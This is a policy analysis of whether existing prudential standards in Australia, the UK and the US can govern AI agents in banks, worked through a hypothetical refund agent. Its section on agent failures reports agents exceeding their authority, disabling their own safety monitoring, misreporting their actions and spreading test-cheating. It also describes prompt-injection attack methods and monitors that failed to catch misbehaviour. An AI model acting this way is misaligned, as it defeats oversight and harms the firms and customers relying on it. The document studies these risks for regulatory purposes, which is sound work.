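# Can existing technology-neutral prudential standards govern AI agents in finance without new law?

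## AI agents and the prudential rules that already apply to financial firms

Prudential regulation aims to keep banks, insurers and pension funds safe and able to meet their promises. Most of its rules predate AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Regulators in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have relied mainly on rules that apply to any technology. How well that works depends on what agents do, what the rules require, and how much a regulator can change without new legislation.

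### What makes a system an agent

In July 2026 Sheldon Mills published *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. The review defines an agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy, using tools to reach particular goals and adapting as conditions change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent as software that combines one or more AI models with other components, and what it can do depends as much on its tools and permissions as on the models.

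A hypothetical example shows how AI agents differ from older systems. A bank runs a refund agent on a supplier's model. The agent reads customers' messages, decides 4,000 disputed card payments a day, and pays refunds that average $120 and are capped at $500.

A credit-scoring model does much less than the refund agent. It takes a set list of facts about an applicant and returns a number, which a separate process uses to approve or refuse the loan. Mills observes that many of these older systems had well-defined tasks and behaved predictably once in use. A chatbot is more flexible because it runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that firms usually buy from an outside supplier. But its output is text. It could explain the dispute procedure to a customer or draft a reply for a clerk, and a person would still choose what happened next, whereas the refund agent looks up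 the transaction, reaches a decision and moves the money itself.

Mills complains that vendors and firms increasingly apply the word "agentic" to old rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. In his view, a genuine agent decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a human. He argues that what matters to a regulator is what the system may do, how much it decides alone and where it needs human approval.

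### Five roles for the human

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They divide it into five levels based on the user's role. Mills applies these levels to retail finance, and the last column below shows how they apply to the refund agent.

| Human role | Division of work | Mills's example | The refund agent |
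|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human does the task and calls on AI for help | Summarising product terms | A clerk asks for a summary of the complaint |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Comparing savings products with the user | Clerk and agent divide the checks between them |
| Consultant | The AI leads and the human gives guidance | Building a switching plan and asking for preferences | The agent works the case and asks the clerk about an unclear receipt |
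| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions and the human signs off key steps | Preparing a transfer for approval | The agent proposes a refund and the clerk releases the money |
| Observer | The AI acts within agreed limits and the human monitors | Executing approved actions and logging them | The agent pays and staff review the log afterwards |

The word "consultant" can refer to either the AI or the human. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, includes both the scale from Feng and colleagues and an earlier one from Morris and colleagues (2023). In the earlier scale, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a human calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues make the human the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. Mills's executive summary describes an AI that recommends while the human decides, which is closer to the Morris version. In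 his fuller account, the AI leads and the human guides, which is the sense used in the table.

A bank can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its model. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A developer can reduce agency by giving the agent fewer tools. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a great deal of autonomy. The refund agent's $500 limit restricts what it can do, while requiring a clerk to release each payment would restrict its autonomy.

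The second kind of restriction costs more. Spending two minutes on each of 4,000 disputes a day would take 133 hours of work, or about seventeen full-time staff. That gives a bank a strong reason to move its staff from approving decisions to observing them. Mills sees the deeper problems of consent, accountability and redress arising when people are observers and no human makes the individual decision, but he thinks few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous.

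### How far financial firms have gone

The best recent evidence for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank ran this survey, the fourth in a series, with the FCA and published it on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% were using agents and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year.

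Most of this use is cautious. Of the 105 firms, which could report more than one kind of use, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% let agents carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, meaning a human must approve certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with limited human involvement in real time.

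The share of firms with some agent that acts without case-by-case approval could be a good deal higher than 2%. The refund agent pays without asking anyone, but it does so under a fixed limit and a written refund policy, so its bank might well have counted it among the 46% rather than the 2%. The tasks firms give their agents are more reassuring. Office productivity and coding agents were the most common. About 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, and no more than 9% had, or planned to have within a year, any agent for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The refund agent both initiates payments and approves customer outcomes, so it goes further than nearly all current practice.

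The survey covers only the firms that took part, which may use AI more than firms unwilling to fill in a long questionnaire about it. The share of respondents using any kind of AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, though the regulators caution that the samples and scope differed. The technology has changed faster than the share of firms using it. Foundation models made up 17% of uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In 2026, generative AI, a closely related but not identical category, accounted for 56% of reported systems. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) put the share of firms worldwide experimenting with agentic AI at 52% in April.

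Australia has no comparable count, but the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees in late 2025. In a letter to the industry, APRA (2026) reported that all of them were adopting AI and that many were trialling or introducing it in software engineering, claims triage, loan processing, fraud and scam disruption, customer interaction and generating insights. These uses cover AI in general, not only agents. APRA also found that controls over identity and access had not yet adjusted to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents", and that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess them. In November, Wood (2026) reported in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* that APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, thought two of the regulator's three AI concerns had escalated.

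### What prudential rules protect, and the rules in force

A bank must repay depositors on demand, and an insurer must pay claims that may arise years after it collected the premium. Customers cannot tell from outside whether a firm will be able to pay, and one firm's failure can bring down others, so prudential supervisors monitor firms on their behalf. Supervisors long concentrated on firms' finances, especially how much capital they held against losses. They now also regulate operational risk, which arises from failed processes or systems, from what people do or fail to do, and from outside events. An AI agent that pays the wrong people clearly creates operational risk under this definition.

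This purpose also limits what prudential rules cover. If the refund agent turns down thirty honest customers, they lose money, but the bank is as safe as before. Conduct regulators such as the FCA are mainly responsible for that kind of harm, although prudential and conduct regulation overlap, since Australian firms must manage conduct risk as part of their operational risk.

Two Australian standards matter most here. Under APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), a firm must manage its operational risks, control the risks from its service providers, and keep its critical operations running through severe disruption. Critical operations are those whose disruption would seriously harm customers or the firm's role in the financial system. The standard first took effect on 1 July 2025, and the current version dates from 1 July 2026. APRA's *Prudential Standard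 CPS 234 Information Security* (2019) covers the protection of information and information technology, including what outside parties manage for the firm.

In the UK, the operational resilience rules of the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, have applied since March 2022. The rules require a firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it may allow. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and in effect since May 2024, sets out principles for managing model risk in banks, which is the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs.

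The Federal Reserve's April 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, made validation, the independent checking of models, a routine part of banking. SR 26-2 replaced it in April 2026 and does not cover agentic AI.

### Technology-neutral and principles-based rules

A technology-neutral rule sets a duty or an outcome without naming the technology a firm uses to meet it. CPS 234, for example, attaches duties to "information assets", which it defines as information and information technology, including software, hardware and data. The refund agent is software, so the standard has covered it since its first day in use, though APRA wrote the definition years before banks had such agents. A rule requiring an employee to approve every refund that an AI agent proposes would specify exactly what the bank must do, but the bank could argue that its system was not really an agent. That argument might succeed,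 because firms use the word loosely.

A principles-based rule sets the standard a firm must meet and lets the firm choose how to meet it. Under CPS 234, a firm must have security controls "commensurate with" the threats it faces and the criticality and sensitivity of the asset. That phrase does not specify which tests the refund agent needs or how many.

A technology-neutral rule can still be exact. CPS 230 requires a firm to notify APRA of a material operational incident within 72 hours, whether an AI agent, a flood or a clerk caused it.

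APRA describes its framework as principle-based and "technology and vendor agnostic". Mills also finds the UK's principles and outcomes-based approach sound, and reports that respondents to his review, including firms, wanted clarity about how it applies to AI rather than changes to it. Yet APRA also criticises firms for treating AI risk as "just another technology" and so missing, among other things, that models can change their behaviour after deployment. These two positions are in some tension, because a rule that never mentions agents can bind a firm that uses them but leaves the firm to work out how agents are different. APRA found that few firms had put such governance into practice. There is disagreement about whether AI-specific rules would do better.

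### What counts as new law

Regulators can change what firms must do in several ways, only one of which requires a new statute. These options can be ranked from easiest to hardest to carry out.

The lowest level is supervisory guidance, in which a regulator states what it expects without creating a new legal duty. Examples are APRA's letter on AI and the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA document, published in late November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

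The next option is a binding standard that the regulator writes or amends under powers it already has. One APRA member, Geoff Summerhayes, signed APRA (2018), the instrument that created CPS 234, under existing banking, insurance and superannuation acts. Amendments can be quick and narrow. On 30 April 2026, APRA (2026) finalised changes to CPS 230 that exempt firms from some contractual requirements when they deal with central banks and certain other unusual suppliers. APRA issued its letter on AI the same day, choosing guidance rather than an amendment to the standard.

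Designating a supplier is a larger step, because it extends oversight to a company that may hold no financial licence. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which places it under the direct oversight of the financial regulators. Parliament granted this power in 2023, so each designation needs a government decision but no new legislation.

The highest level is an act of parliament or Congress, which is, strictly speaking, the only level that is new law. A legislature has to act when the regulator lacks the power to do so, for instance over a company or activity that no existing statute lets it regulate.

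### Three questions for every rule

A rule governs an AI agent in practice if it covers the agent, if compliance would prevent a failure or at least reveal it, and if the supervisor can see the failure and act.

Suppose the refund agent misreads the bank's policy and wrongly pays 300 claims a day, at $120 each. CPS 230 covers the agent because the error is a failure of an internal system, but complying with the standard might not reveal the error. The bank must test its controls as often as the materiality of the risk demands, so it might find the mistake the next morning or the next quarter, depending on how it had rated that risk. APRA is even less likely to find out, because the duty to notify it applies to incidents that the bank itself judges likely to have a material financial impact or a material effect on its ability to maintain critical operations. A large bank could reasonably decide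 that losing $36,000 a day meets neither test. After ninety days, the bank would have lost $3.2 million, possibly without notifying APRA.

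## How AI agents fail

An agent that misreads a refund policy repeats an ordinary mistake many times. Agents can also lose track of a long task, follow a stranger's instructions, exceed their authority or misreport what they did. Their behaviour can change when a supplier updates the model, and one agent can copy another's faulty behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from simulated tests and from AI developers' accounts of their own incidents, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong inside a bank.

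### Errors that build up over long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, mistakes at different steps are independent, and any mistake makes the task fail. The chance of completing a task of n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten steps and 60% for fifty. To complete fifty-step tasks 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one mistake per 5,000 steps.

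Real mistakes are not independent, so the formula can predict too many failed runs or too few. A hundred runs of fifty steps will contain about fifty mistakes if each step is 99% reliable. If the mistakes fall at random, about forty runs will contain at least one. But if an agent that takes a wrong turn keeps going wrong, the same fifty mistakes might all fall in ten disastrous runs, leaving the other ninety clean. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independence a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law, and concludes that runs tend to end either well or very badly.

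Accuracy can also decline during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also found that reliability fell faster with task length than the formula predicts, and attributed this to correlation between errors. But correlation alone would produce more error-free runs than the formula predicts, as in the example above, so an error rate that rises during the run seems a better explanation.

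An agent could do better than the formula by noticing and correcting its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) looked for this in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It used an AI model to trace each failure to the original mistake, which typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own messages or observations contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that catching the first error matters more than making fewer errors.

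*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) is the test closest to the refund agent's work. It consists of 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Four current models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) each attempted every task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in all. When the models received the whole assignment at the start, they fully completed 34% to 55% of attempts, depending on the model. When a simulated employee supplied information, approved actions and changed instructions along the way, they fully completed 36.5% to 44%. Few successes were repeatable. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which did best on the assignments given in full at the start, succeeded in all eight attempts on only eight of those 25 tasks.

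In 574 attempts at those assignments, the agent reached the right main decision, but in 173 of them it did not complete the actions that the decision required. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for returned goods. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the processing fees from the credit and then charged them again separately, which in most cases left the customer $344.20 short.

These tasks are more involved than most card disputes, so the refund agent should complete a larger share of its work. The test also has weaknesses, because one of the four models played the employee and another did the main grading.

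### Prompt injection

A foundation model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one item the agent would read. To succeed, they generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because the attackers could see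 the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

A low success rate per attempt offers less protection if the attacker can keep trying. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of the tasks, but when the attacker could revise the text and retry up to 64 times, success rose to between 31% and 95%. Against Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, 41% of attacks aimed at producing a false answer succeeded, but only 8% of those aimed at changing something in an application did. That is mildly reassuring for payments, although 84% of the latter kind succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

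Attacks that stay close to the real task are also harder to resist. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant writing a workshop announcement. An injected instruction to print "HACKED" instead of the announcement is easy to recognise as foreign, but an instruction to move the start time from ten o'clock to eleven leaves an announcement that looks normal. With three attempts per task, attacks designed to produce this kind of incorrect answer succeeded more often than obvious attacks against all seven models tested. Against one model specially trained to resist injection, 3.2% of the obvious attacks and 36.7% of the subtle ones succeeded. A bank that tests its agent only with obvious attacks could therefore badly overestimate the agent's security.

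### Acting beyond what the owner intended

Developers train agents to persist when blocked, which is much of what makes them useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents carried out a break-in. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives as one lesson that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended.

The most detailed account of such behaviour comes from another developer, Anthropic. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The instructions in each test stated that the model had no internet access, but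 a configuration error had left the connection open.

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In its September assessment, it withdrew that explanation as too generous. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic describes the two faults as recklessness and reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion let the task continue.

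The testers had asked the models to carry out an attack and had switched off the safeguards that protect released versions. Anthropic found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which agents weakened safeguards during routine work. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history. In a case discovered three days later, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitoring to make it match a reference version. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.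 The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. OpenAI suggested that the agents may have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

Agents exceeded their authority in simulated banking too. Nine of the tasks in Rupawalla's test required approval for a specific payment. Agents made the payment in 255 attempts, 31 times without approval and ten times for an amount other than the one approved. Grok 4.7 never broke the rule in its 67 attempts, although it completed the smallest share of the assignments given at the start. Because an agent that completes fewer tasks can still stay within its authority, a bank would need to test the two separately.

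### False or incomplete reports

An agent's account of its work is text from the same model, and it can be wrong even when the underlying records are right. The agent that removed the monitoring at OpenAI told its user that it had not. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and tried to avoid detection or conceal what it had done, and in five the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the 44 involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The compilers chose cases they found interesting, so the figures are weak evidence of how common deception is.

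Many false reports don't involve deception. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent repaid a truck loan and asked another department to release the bank's claim on the vehicle. In one attempt, the agent told the customer that the claim "has been released" when it had only requested the release. Across the four models, 10 of 32 attempts failed the requirement to report the title's status correctly.

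The software around an agent can also produce a false report. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Having another AI system read the agent's written reasoning may not solve these problems. Anthropic tested such monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Records that the agent does not write itself, such as a payment ledger, are much better evidence.

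### Changed behaviour after a model update

A bank that runs an agent on a supplier's model controls the agent's instructions, tools and limits, but not the model's training. When the supplier updates the model, the agent can behave differently even though the bank has changed nothing.

Rates of harmful behaviour can differ greatly between model versions. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks.

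Both changes were improvements, but an update can make an agent better in one respect and worse in another. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. If a bank checked its agent by reading that reasoning, the agent would behave better after the update, but the bank's check on it would be less effective.

Newer or more capable models are not reliably better at resisting prompt injection. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano. A bank that switches to a larger model for better decisions could get an agent that is easier to hijack.

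These are laboratory comparisons, and none follows a working agent through an update. The nearest public example concerns a chatbot. According to the forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one update made the model so flattering that the company had to reverse it. Users could notice the flattery, but a shift in how an agent decides claims might show up only in statistics on its decisions.

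### Bad behaviour that spreads between agents

Firms increasingly run groups of agents that read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such groups. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, whose plans were recorded in advance, with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failed test or report the fault. When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put these agents in teams with a shared record of their submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest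 work.

Vaid's explanation is that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows other agents a method that works. Permission by itself had a large effect. When agents working alone read one extra sentence saying that code that passed the tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw only an empty record.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% where they posted none.

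These numbers may not apply to a bank, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating also faded. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem, and when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, earlier exposure made little difference. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, the experiments show that testing an agent alone can miss how it will behave in a group.

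### Few public cases from financial firms

Very few failures of AI agents inside banks, insurers or pension funds have been publicly documented. The catalogue of 44 incidents draws on the compilers' own tests, developers' publications and two anonymous company reports, and it names no financial firm.

Limited use probably explains part of this, since hardly any UK firms yet give agents broad autonomy. But a firm also has little reason to publicise a failure that outsiders have not noticed. Even OpenAI, which publishes reports on its agents' misbehaviour, did not disclose that a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until Reuters reported it (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). Outsiders who hear of an incident may also be unable to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and only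 the firm or its supplier holds most of this information. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that agents in finance are working well.

### How the refund agent could fail

The refund agent handles each dispute in about eight steps. It reads the customer's message, finds the transaction, fetches the merchant's evidence, checks the customer's earlier claims, looks up the refund policy, decides, pays if the claim succeeds, then writes to the customer and records its reasons. Several copies of the agent share the work and can read notes on past cases. Staff review the log afterwards.

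If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, about 92% of disputes will go through without a mistake. The other 8%, or 309 disputes a day, will contain at least one. Some of those mistakes will be harmless, but others will mean a wrongful payment or an honest customer turned away. For instance, the agent might refund a purchase that the merchant has already refunded, much as the agents in Rupawalla's test charged the same fees twice.

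A receipt that a customer attaches could contain a prompt injection. A subtle one could make the agent treat a $48 purchase as a $480 one. The refund would still be under the $500 limit and would look like any other. A fraudster with several accounts could adjust the wording and try again.

Plain lying may also work. Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, had a simulated caller try to defraud four banking agents in 107 scripted attacks, and the agents withstood between 49% and 65% of them. When customers' disputes or reimbursement claims contradicted their own account records, the agents withstood between two and seven of nine attacks. These results are preliminary and come from a single trial of each attack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) suggests that refunds are a weak point because the agent uses the same tool for proper and improper refunds, so only a check against the policy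 can distinguish them.

The agent could exceed its authority even if no criminal were involved. It might split a valid $800 claim into two payments of $400, each within its limit, which would defeat the limit's purpose. It might then record only one $400 refund, or tell a customer that the money has been paid when the payment is still pending. Staff who read only the agent's log would miss both errors, but they would find them if they compared the log with the payment ledger.

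The supplier may offer its own monitoring. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if it finds a possible problem. The review runs separately from the agent's work, so the agent could issue a refund before the service stops it, and stopping it would not recover the money. OpenAI advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

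An update to the supplier's model might make the agent slightly more likely to approve claims. If it approved 75% of claims instead of 70%, the bank would pay another 200 refunds a day, costing $24,000 daily, and its own records of software changes would not include the update. Whether the bank knew about the update beforehand would depend largely on its contract with the supplier.

Bad behaviour could spread through the shared notes. One copy of the agent might discover that an automated check accepts cases marked "merchant did not respond" without evidence from the merchant. If its note shows that the check accepted the case, other copies may do the same. Each refund could be under $500 and carry a valid reason code, so neither the limit nor the check would stop it.

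## Keeping essential services running: CPS 230 and UK operational resilience

Some of these failures would stop the refund agent, and others would leave it running at full speed but getting cases wrong. Operational resilience rules deal mainly with services that stop. They treat disruption as inevitable, so a firm must set a limit in advance on how much it can tolerate and show that it can stay within that limit. CPS 230 also imposes broader operational risk duties, which apply whether or not a service stops.

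### Choosing which services to protect

Australia's CPS 230 gives firms a minimum list of critical operations. A bank must include payments, deposit-taking, custody, settlements and clearing. An insurer must include claims processing, and a superannuation trustee must include investment management and fund administration. Every firm must also include customer enquiries and the systems that support its critical operations. A firm can leave something off if it can justify the decision. In its non-binding guide to the standard, *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), APRA expects the firm to record its reasons, have a senior accountable person approve them and review them every year. The firm only has to send them to APRA if asked.

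The refund agent pays customers and answers their messages, so its work very probably belongs to a critical operation.

UK firms draw up their own lists, and the two regulators apply different tests. In its supervisory statement SS1/21, the PRA expects a fairly short list of services whose disruption could threaten the firm's safety and soundness, UK financial stability or, for insurers, policyholder protection. The FCA is more concerned with harm to customers and markets. In *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, the handbook chapter that contains its rules, it tells firms to consider how many clients use a service, how vulnerable those clients are and whether they could get the service elsewhere.

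A large bank could probably survive weeks without deciding any card disputes, so it might reasonably leave the service off its PRA list. But a customer cannot take a dispute to another bank, which is a good reason to put the service on the FCA list. If the bank left it off both, it would not have to set an impact tolerance for refunds.

### Mapping what the agent depends on

The firm then documents the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs. CPS 230 also requires it to record service providers, the links between these resources, and the associated risks and controls. For the refund agent, the map would include the supplier's model, the bank's instructions to it, the transaction records, the merchants' evidence, the payment system, and the staff who review the log.

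The PRA expects firms to update their maps at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. Replacing clerks with an agent would clearly be a significant change, and under the FCA's rules a material change to the business also requires new scenario tests. An update to the supplier's model is a harder case, because it might leave the map unchanged. A bank that records only "AI model" will know what has failed in an outage, but it also needs to record the model's version to explain why decisions changed on a particular day.

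### Setting limits on disruption

CPS 230 requires three limits, called tolerance levels, for every critical operation. They cover how long a disruption may last, how much data the firm may lose, and the minimum service it must provide while using alternative arrangements. The UK rules always require a time limit, and firms add other measures where appropriate.

| | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
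| Time | Required | Required |
| Data loss | Required | No separate limit required, though the FCA tells firms to consider it |
| Minimum service | Required while alternative arrangements are in use | Optional, for example a percentage of normal capacity |
| Accuracy of decisions | No limit required | No limit required, but the PRA expects a service to have sufficient integrity |
| Who sets the limits | The firm, though APRA can change them or set its own | The firm, though the FCA can require changes |

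An Australian bank might allow refunds to be interrupted for up to 24 hours, with the loss of up to one hour's data, and promise to decide at least 1,000 cases a day by other means. A UK bank could similarly require that refunds not fall below 25% of normal capacity for more than 24 hours.

The limit on data loss matters more for an agent that pays people than for one that only answers questions. If disputes arrive evenly through the day, an hour's records cover about 167 of them. At a 70% approval rate, the bank would pay about 117 refunds twice, at a cost of $14,000, if it lost those records and reran the cases without checking the payment ledger.

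UK firms set their limit on disruption at the point where any more would put the regulator's objectives at risk, regardless of how likely the disruption is or what might cause it. A bank that answers to both UK regulators needs a separate limit for each. In the PRA's example, a firm that holds securities for clients judges that customers would suffer harm after six hours, but that its own safety would be at risk only after eight. The firm can satisfy both limits by building its systems to meet the six-hour one.

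### Testing the plan and fixing weaknesses

Firms must test whether they could stay within their limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Australian firms need a testing programme that covers every critical operation and includes an annual exercise. Their scenarios must include the failure of an important supplier. The FCA suggests five scenarios to consider: damaged or manipulated data, the absence of facilities or key people, the loss of a supplier's services, disruption at other market participants, and the loss or reduction of the firm's own technology.

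The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed their limits, because a board learns more from seeing where a service breaks than from another successful test. After each test or real disruption, UK firms must review what went wrong and make the necessary improvements. In Australia, the board must review test results and oversee any follow-up, and the firm must fix the root causes of material weaknesses.

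Both regimes are quite new in their full form, so there has been little time to learn how well they work for AI agents. UK firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their impact tolerances. Smaller Australian institutions had until July 2026 to meet CPS 230's requirements on business continuity and scenario analysis, according to Bright Law's *APRA prudential standard on operational risk management commences*.

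### When the refund agent stops

The rules work well when the supplier's model goes down. Staff notice at once, the bank's map shows that refunds depend on the model, and the continuity plan sets out who takes over. CPS 230 requires the bank to maintain the people and technology needed to carry out the plan, so a plan that relies on clerks who have since left would not comply.

APRA applied this to AI in its April letter, stating that "credible fallback processes are required" where AI supports critical operations. Although the letter does not bind firms, it shows how APRA is likely to read the existing duty to keep a credible continuity plan. APRA found that few of the firms it examined had demonstrated robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider.

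The obvious fallback for the refund agent is to have people decide the cases. If a clerk takes ten minutes per case, 4,000 cases take about 667 hours, so the bank would need 89 clerks working seven and a half hours each, every day. It probably introduced the agent to avoid needing them, and any clerks who have moved to other jobs will gradually forget the refund policy.

A minimum service level makes this more affordable. Deciding 1,000 cases a day takes about 22 people, who could start with customers in financial difficulty. The other 3,000 cases each day would join a backlog, so a three-day outage would leave 9,000 waiting. If the agent could then work at twice its normal rate, it would clear the backlog in a little over two days.

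The bank could also pay every claim without checking it. If it normally approves 70% of claims, this would add 1,200 refunds a day, costing $144,000. This might be sensible for small claims on a single bad day, but fraudsters would soon hear about it. A second agent built on another supplier's model would be cheaper to run than either option. But it might decide the same cases differently, so the bank would have to test it as carefully as the first and keep testing it while it sat unused.

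Mills agrees that firms can map their AI dependencies, set tolerances for them, keep contingency arrangements and test the result. But he lists operational resilience among the first regimes to come under strain, even when AI is only a tool for human staff, because many firms may rely on the same few providers. He expects each firm's own precautions to become less adequate as that reliance grows. An outage at one supplier could leave several banks needing trained dispute clerks at the same time.

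### When the refund agent keeps running but gets worse

Now suppose the model never goes down, but an update makes the agent misread one kind of merchant evidence. Its rate of wrong decisions rises from 1% to 4%, or from 40 cases a day to 160. If all 120 extra errors are refunds the bank should have refused, they cost it $14,400 a day. After thirty days, the bank has made 3,600 extra wrong decisions and lost $432,000.

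This would not breach any of the three Australian limits. The service has stayed available. The bank has lost no data, and its ledger accurately records payments that the bank should not have made. The minimum service level applies while the bank is using alternative arrangements, but the bank is still using its normal ones. A lawyer could argue that a service giving wrong answers is "disrupted", since the glossary in APRA's guide does not define the word. However, the guide describes the time limit as the longest a service can be "unavailable", which suggests that APRA had outages in mind.

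Measuring volume as well as time would not help much. Even if a UK bank counted only correct decisions, its daily total would fall by just 3%, from 3,960 to 3,840. That would come nowhere near breaching the example tolerance of 25% of normal capacity.

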